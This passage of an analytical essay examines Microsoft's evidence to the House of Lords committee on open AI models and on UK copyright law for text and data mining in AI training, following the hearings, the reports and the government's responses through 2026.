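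Microsoft later turned some of these ideas into company policy. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) sets out checks on whether its most capable models could help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, or could act dangerously on their own. Microsoft has committed to pausing development and deployment if it cannot reduce a risk sufficiently. It also still publishes the weights of its small Phi models, which is consistent with what Larter said because they are well below the frontier. But small models are improving too. Microsoft pointed out in its 2024 comment that Phi-2 could outperform much larger models, so a small model is not necessarily safe to release.

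### Could open models catch up?

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee predicted that open models would spread quickly but were unlikely to outclass the best closed ones on a broad set of tests within three years. It said some small open models already compared well with the largest models on a narrower range of tests. Two witnesses had also given it reason to expect rapid progress. Brooks said in September 2023 that an open model released the week before, with funding from the government of Abu Dhabi, rivalled GPT-3.5, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Hogarth said that GPT-3 had been the only model of its scale when OpenAI trained it and there must now be more than 100. He expected about ten on the scale of GPT-4 by mid-2024. His figures included both open and closed models.

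Some open models have since overtaken GPT-4. That does not refute the committee's forecast, because the best closed models have advanced as well.

The committee expected open models to attract people who did not need the most advanced capabilities. But if open models keep catching up with earlier closed ones, the practical case for Microsoft's caution weakens. Withholding the weights of a model with a dangerous capability may only delay access to that capability until someone else publishes a model that has it. The delay is still valuable if defenders use it to repair their systems.

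## Should AI developers pay for the text they train on?

Microsoft argued that AI developers should not have to pay for text that is publicly available and legally accessed. The House of Lords report quotes Microsoft's submission as saying that mining such works "should not require a licence" and was "not copyright infringement". Dan Conway, chief executive of the Publishers Association, told the inquiry that developers were infringing copyright "on an absolutely massive scale".

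### The law on text and data mining

Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, anyone who copies a protected work in the UK needs the owner's permission unless an exception applies. Text and data mining, which means using a computer to find patterns in large amounts of material, usually involves copying the material first. The Act's exception for it covers only non-commercial research. A university linguist with access to a newspaper archive may copy it to study how English is changing, but a company that copies it to build a product needs a licence.

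In 2022 the Intellectual Property Office, the government body responsible for copyright, proposed extending the exception to cover commercial mining. The committee objected in an earlier report on the creative industries, and the government dropped the plan. It asked a working group to write a voluntary code by the summer of 2023, but there was still no code when Larter appeared that November.

### Lord Foster's question

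In question 77 of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee hearing, Lord Foster of Bath said that a developer training a commercial model clearly needed a licence, because the law depended on the purpose of the copying. Sherman said he was no expert on copyright and could not say whether Meta had trained on copyrighted works. He was wary of forcing developers to negotiate with individual owners, or to pay for content with no economic value to them.

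Larter said the law should protect copyright owners but also let people build on existing knowledge. He wanted the UK to clarify that it had an exception for text and data mining, as a government review by Sir Patrick Vallance had recommended. Foster asked whether owners should be reimbursed when a developer used their work for profit. Larter replied that clarity was important and that models needed large datasets. Foster accepted that payment would be difficult to arrange, but asked again whether "the creator should be reimbursed". Larter mentioned the EU and Japan and warned about competition.

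Microsoft's witness implied that AI developers should not have to pay for the text they train on, though he never said so directly. He supported a copyright exception under which developers would not need a licence, so most copyright owners would have nothing to charge for.

Lord Griffiths of Burry Port, an author, said he had to discuss payment with other copyright holders whenever he wanted to quote them. He accepted that models needed wide training data but thought "common decency" was also involved. The Bishop of Leeds asked whether developers had to scrape everything, wherever it came from. Sherman answered that website owners could already refuse scraping through robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid.

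Computer Weekly's *Microsoft and Meta quizzed on AI copyright* reported that both companies appeared to want UK law changed. This was awkward for Microsoft because it had claimed that mining was "not copyright infringement". A new exception would add only certainty if that claim was right, but if it was wrong, developers who had trained commercial models in the UK without permission had broken the law. Larter's request to "clarify" the law did not specify whether such training was already legal.

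### Larter's four arguments

Larter began by saying that a model learns associations between ideas and is "not necessarily sucking anything up". The committee heard evidence that supports this. Developers break text into short sequences called tokens, and the finished model holds statistical patterns drawn from them. Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha said it was technically impossible to trace a sentence back to a handful of sources.

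But Foster had asked about making the model, and a developer must collect the text before training on it. Hayleigh Bosher, a copyright specialist at Brunel University London, told the committee that the Act covers storing a work electronically, and that the exceptions for temporary copies are too narrow for LLMs. She also thought it misleading to compare a model to a person reading a book, since developers have a commercial purpose. A consultant who reads a textbook for work has a commercial purpose too, so the better distinction is that the consultant does not copy the book.

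Larter also argued that other countries already have exceptions, but he did not mention their conditions. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy works for text and data mining only if they have lawful access, and they may keep the copies only for as long as the mining requires. Owners can also opt out, in which case the developer needs permission. For works published online, owners can opt out with a notice that software can read. Eleonora Rosati, a law professor, said in evidence published by UK Parliament that such exceptions were for text and data mining under specific conditions, "not AI training as such".

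The EU's opt-out system supports a compromise between free use and compulsory licensing. Richard Mollet of RELX, a large information business, told the committee that the system worked tolerably well. Getty Images, a picture agency, objected that copyright requires permission in advance. A publishers' body pointed out that developers cannot easily remove a work's influence from a model after training, so an opt-out may come too late. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, added that publishers often could not tell whether a crawler was collecting pages for a search engine or for AI training, so they risked losing readers who came from search if they blocked it.

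Lord Kamall asked what would happen if developers refused to pay and trained on less data. Larter said a shortage of good data would harm models' performance, safety and security, and that models needed representative data to avoid bias. He was probably right about the effects of poor data, but developers can also get data through licences, so his argument supports free use only if licensing cannot supply enough text. The committee heard conflicting evidence on whether it can. The Copyright Licensing Agency, which sells licences on behalf of many owners at once, called such schemes practical. The IP Federation, which represents companies with large patent and copyright holdings, thought them "not feasible for large scale AI".

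Finally, Larter warned that if data became very hard to obtain, only very large companies could train models. Small developers would find it harder to pay than Microsoft. But Sherman had made much the same objection to Larter's proposal for frontier licences a few minutes earlier, and Larter had not withdrawn the proposal. Fees could also vary with a developer's revenue, which would protect newcomers while still making the largest companies pay.

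### The promise to Copilot customers

Larter also cited a commitment Microsoft had announced that September to take on the legal risk if someone brought a copyright claim over material a customer had produced with a Microsoft Copilot. Microsoft later extended this commitment to its Azure OpenAI service. To be covered, customers must leave the safety filters on and take certain precautions.

Foster welcomed the promise but distinguished what a model produces from how a company creates the model. His distinction is sound. Suppose a marketing agency uses Copilot to write a brochure and a novelist recognises her own sentences in it. Microsoft would deal with her claim for the agency. If the model had learned from her novels but never reproduced them, she would get nothing from the promise.

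The promise may still be expensive. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reported that an adviser to the EU's highest court had suggested Google could be liable when answers from its Gemini model infringe copyright. Soon after the hearing, on 27 December 2023, the BBC reported that the New York Times was suing Microsoft and OpenAI for "billions".

### Chapter 8 of the committee's report

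The committee said it was unfair for technology firms to use other people's work commercially "without permission or compensation" and make vast sums from it, but it did not decide whether developers had broken the law. It said copyright was meant to reward creators, prevent unauthorised use and encourage innovation, and that the law was failing to do this.

Viscount Camrose, the minister, had told the committee that the government was waiting for the courts to interpret the law. The committee thought this impractical. It cited Sherman's estimate that the courts would need "a decade or more", and noted that judges might decide cases on narrow grounds or the parties might settle. Meanwhile, it said, copyright owners would lose money and the disputed practices would become normal.

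Its main recommendations were that:

- the government should publish its view on whether copyright law protects owners well enough, and set out options for new legislation if the law was very uncertain;
- if the working group had not settled the dispute by spring 2024, ministers should prepare to settle it themselves;
- owners should have a way to check whether developers had trained on their work;
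- developers should say whether their crawlers collect data for AI training;
- the government should invest in large, high-quality datasets so that developers had more licensed material to use.

Copyright owners wanted the power to check whether developers had used their work, because they cannot enforce their rights without knowing this. Google DeepMind said a scheme for such checks would be technically "challenging". PRS for Music, which collects royalties for songwriters, replied that developers had designed the product and should have built in record-keeping from the start.

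The committee did not choose between an opt-in and an opt-out system, but it wanted copyright owners to be able to fully exercise their rights. It could therefore have accepted an opt-out system like the EU's, but not the unconditional access that Microsoft's submission described.

### The government's reply and the chair's letter

Donelan confirmed in April 2024 that copying without a licence or an exception infringes copyright, but said people disputed how this applied to AI. The working group had failed to agree on a code. She supported greater transparency about training data and mentioned collective licensing as one option. She did not say whether the law protected copyright owners well enough, and said it would be inappropriate to comment on current court cases.

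In her 2 May letter to Donelan, Baroness Stowell called the government's record on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating" and its inaction "a de facto endorsement of tech firms' practices". She contrasted about £400 million for the AI Safety Institute with a "failed series of roundtables" on copyright. She also rejected court cases as an excuse for inaction, because ministers can promise to clarify the law without commenting on a lawsuit. She was right, since Parliament can set a rule for the future whatever a judge decides about past conduct.

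The Publishers Association also criticised the government, saying it had made no "tangible commitments" against mass infringement, according to The Bookseller's *PA boss slams government response to Lords AI report*. Donelan replied to Stowell on 16 May that a solution might require legal clarification, but she did not promise legislation.

### Microsoft's evidence two years later

In December 2024 the new Labour government proposed letting developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. The creative industries overwhelmingly rejected the plan. Parliament then passed the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which required ministers to report on their progress.

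The same Lords committee opened another inquiry, on AI and copyright, and Microsoft submitted evidence dated 17 December 2025. Microsoft's *Written evidence (AIC0012)* again asks for an exception for commercial mining and again cites Japan, the US and the EU. Microsoft was more candid about existing law than it had been in 2023, when it said that mining legally accessed works was not infringement. It now wrote that UK law gave no clear assurance of this and that the present exception was narrow.

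Microsoft now also accepted that authors should have "agency" over the use of their work in training. But it wanted opt-outs to develop through voluntary technical standards, with government guidelines and no legal enforcement. This is weaker than the EU rule, under which a developer cannot rely on the exception if it ignores a valid opt-out. Microsoft nonetheless said its approach aligned with the EU's.

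The other big change was that Microsoft had started paying for some content. It had an agreement with the publisher Informa, and had licensed news from Reuters, Axel Springer and the Financial Times for a Copilot audio feature. In 2023 the Financial Times had complained that developers were choosing not to use the legal routes to its content. Most of these payments are for archives and paywalled material that a developer could not otherwise obtain, or for reusing the publisher's words, so a writer whose work is freely available online would usually get nothing.

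Microsoft's best new argument was about scale. It estimated that developers train models like GPT-4 on the equivalent of 14.4 billion news articles, roughly 1,100 times the New York Times archive. Most websites have no one managing their rights, and many twentieth-century books are out of print but still in copyright, with no clear way to find the owner. This is a strong argument against requiring separate permission for every work but a weaker one against collective licensing, though a collecting body would still have to find the people it owed.

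Microsoft also said that an exception would help with much more than chatbots. For example, its software for detecting images of child abuse has to copy photographs to make digital fingerprints of them. A narrow exception could protect that use without making it free to train commercial models.

Microsoft opposed requiring developers to list their sources. It offered general descriptions of the data and of its crawlers instead, and argued that infringement should depend on how similar an output is to the original. A novelist could not tell from a general description whether a developer had used her book, so Microsoft's offer would not meet the committee's 2024 request.

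Microsoft's account of American law was also too simple. The US has no specific exception for mining, and its courts decide case by case whether copying is "fair use". Microsoft cited two June 2025 rulings in favour of Meta and Anthropic, but the judge in the Anthropic case also held that fair use did not cover the company's library of pirated books. In 2026 a US appeals court ruled against a defunct legal research start-up that had used content from Westlaw, a legal database. The court said this was not a generative AI case, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that lawyers expected to test its reasoning in such cases almost immediately.

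### The law in late 2026

In *AI, Copyright and the Creative Industries*, published on 6 March, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2026) rejected Microsoft's main request. The committee urged ministers to rule out a broad commercial exception, require developers by law to be open about their training data, and help a licensing market grow, according to PPC Land's *Lords demand AI firms disclose training data or face UK licensing freeze* (2026).

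On 18 March the government said the opt-out plan was no longer its preferred option, but it did not choose another. Its *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* said the economic effect of the current text and data mining rules was uncertain, and that they might be limiting growth. SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026) says the government confirmed in its reply to the committee that the law already requires licensing, which is close to what Foster had put to Larter in 2023. The government did not promise a new statute, and said disclosure rules could be costly for small companies or push training overseas.

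Progress since then has been slow. In August, the committee's new chair was still asking the prime minister to act (Keeley, 2026, *Why Andy Burnham needs to offer the music industry protections against AI*). On 13 October, Dame Caroline Dinenage, chair of the House of Commons culture committee, asked in a letter titled *AI and copyright* which minister was now responsible for the subject. She also asked when the government would publish its promised review of how creators can control their work online.

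The courts have not settled the question either. Getty sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, an image generator, but withdrew its claim about training because it could not show that the training happened in the UK. On 4 November 2025 the High Court held that the model was not an infringing copy, because it "does not store or reproduce" Getty's works, as DWF's *The first major UK ruling on generative AI and IP rights* (2025) explains. The ruling supports Larter's description of a finished model, at least for image generators, but it did not decide whether a developer needs a licence to train a model.

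University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) points out that developers can avoid UK copyright law by training abroad. Camrose had warned the committee in 2023 that this would be easy. The Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's appeal in November 2026, but Pinsent Masons, in *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, expected it to leave some questions unanswered. Even a clear duty to buy licences for training in Britain might bring authors little money, because none of the most prominent language models are trained there, according to Onward's *Permission to Learn*, a think-tank paper that supports a copyright exception.
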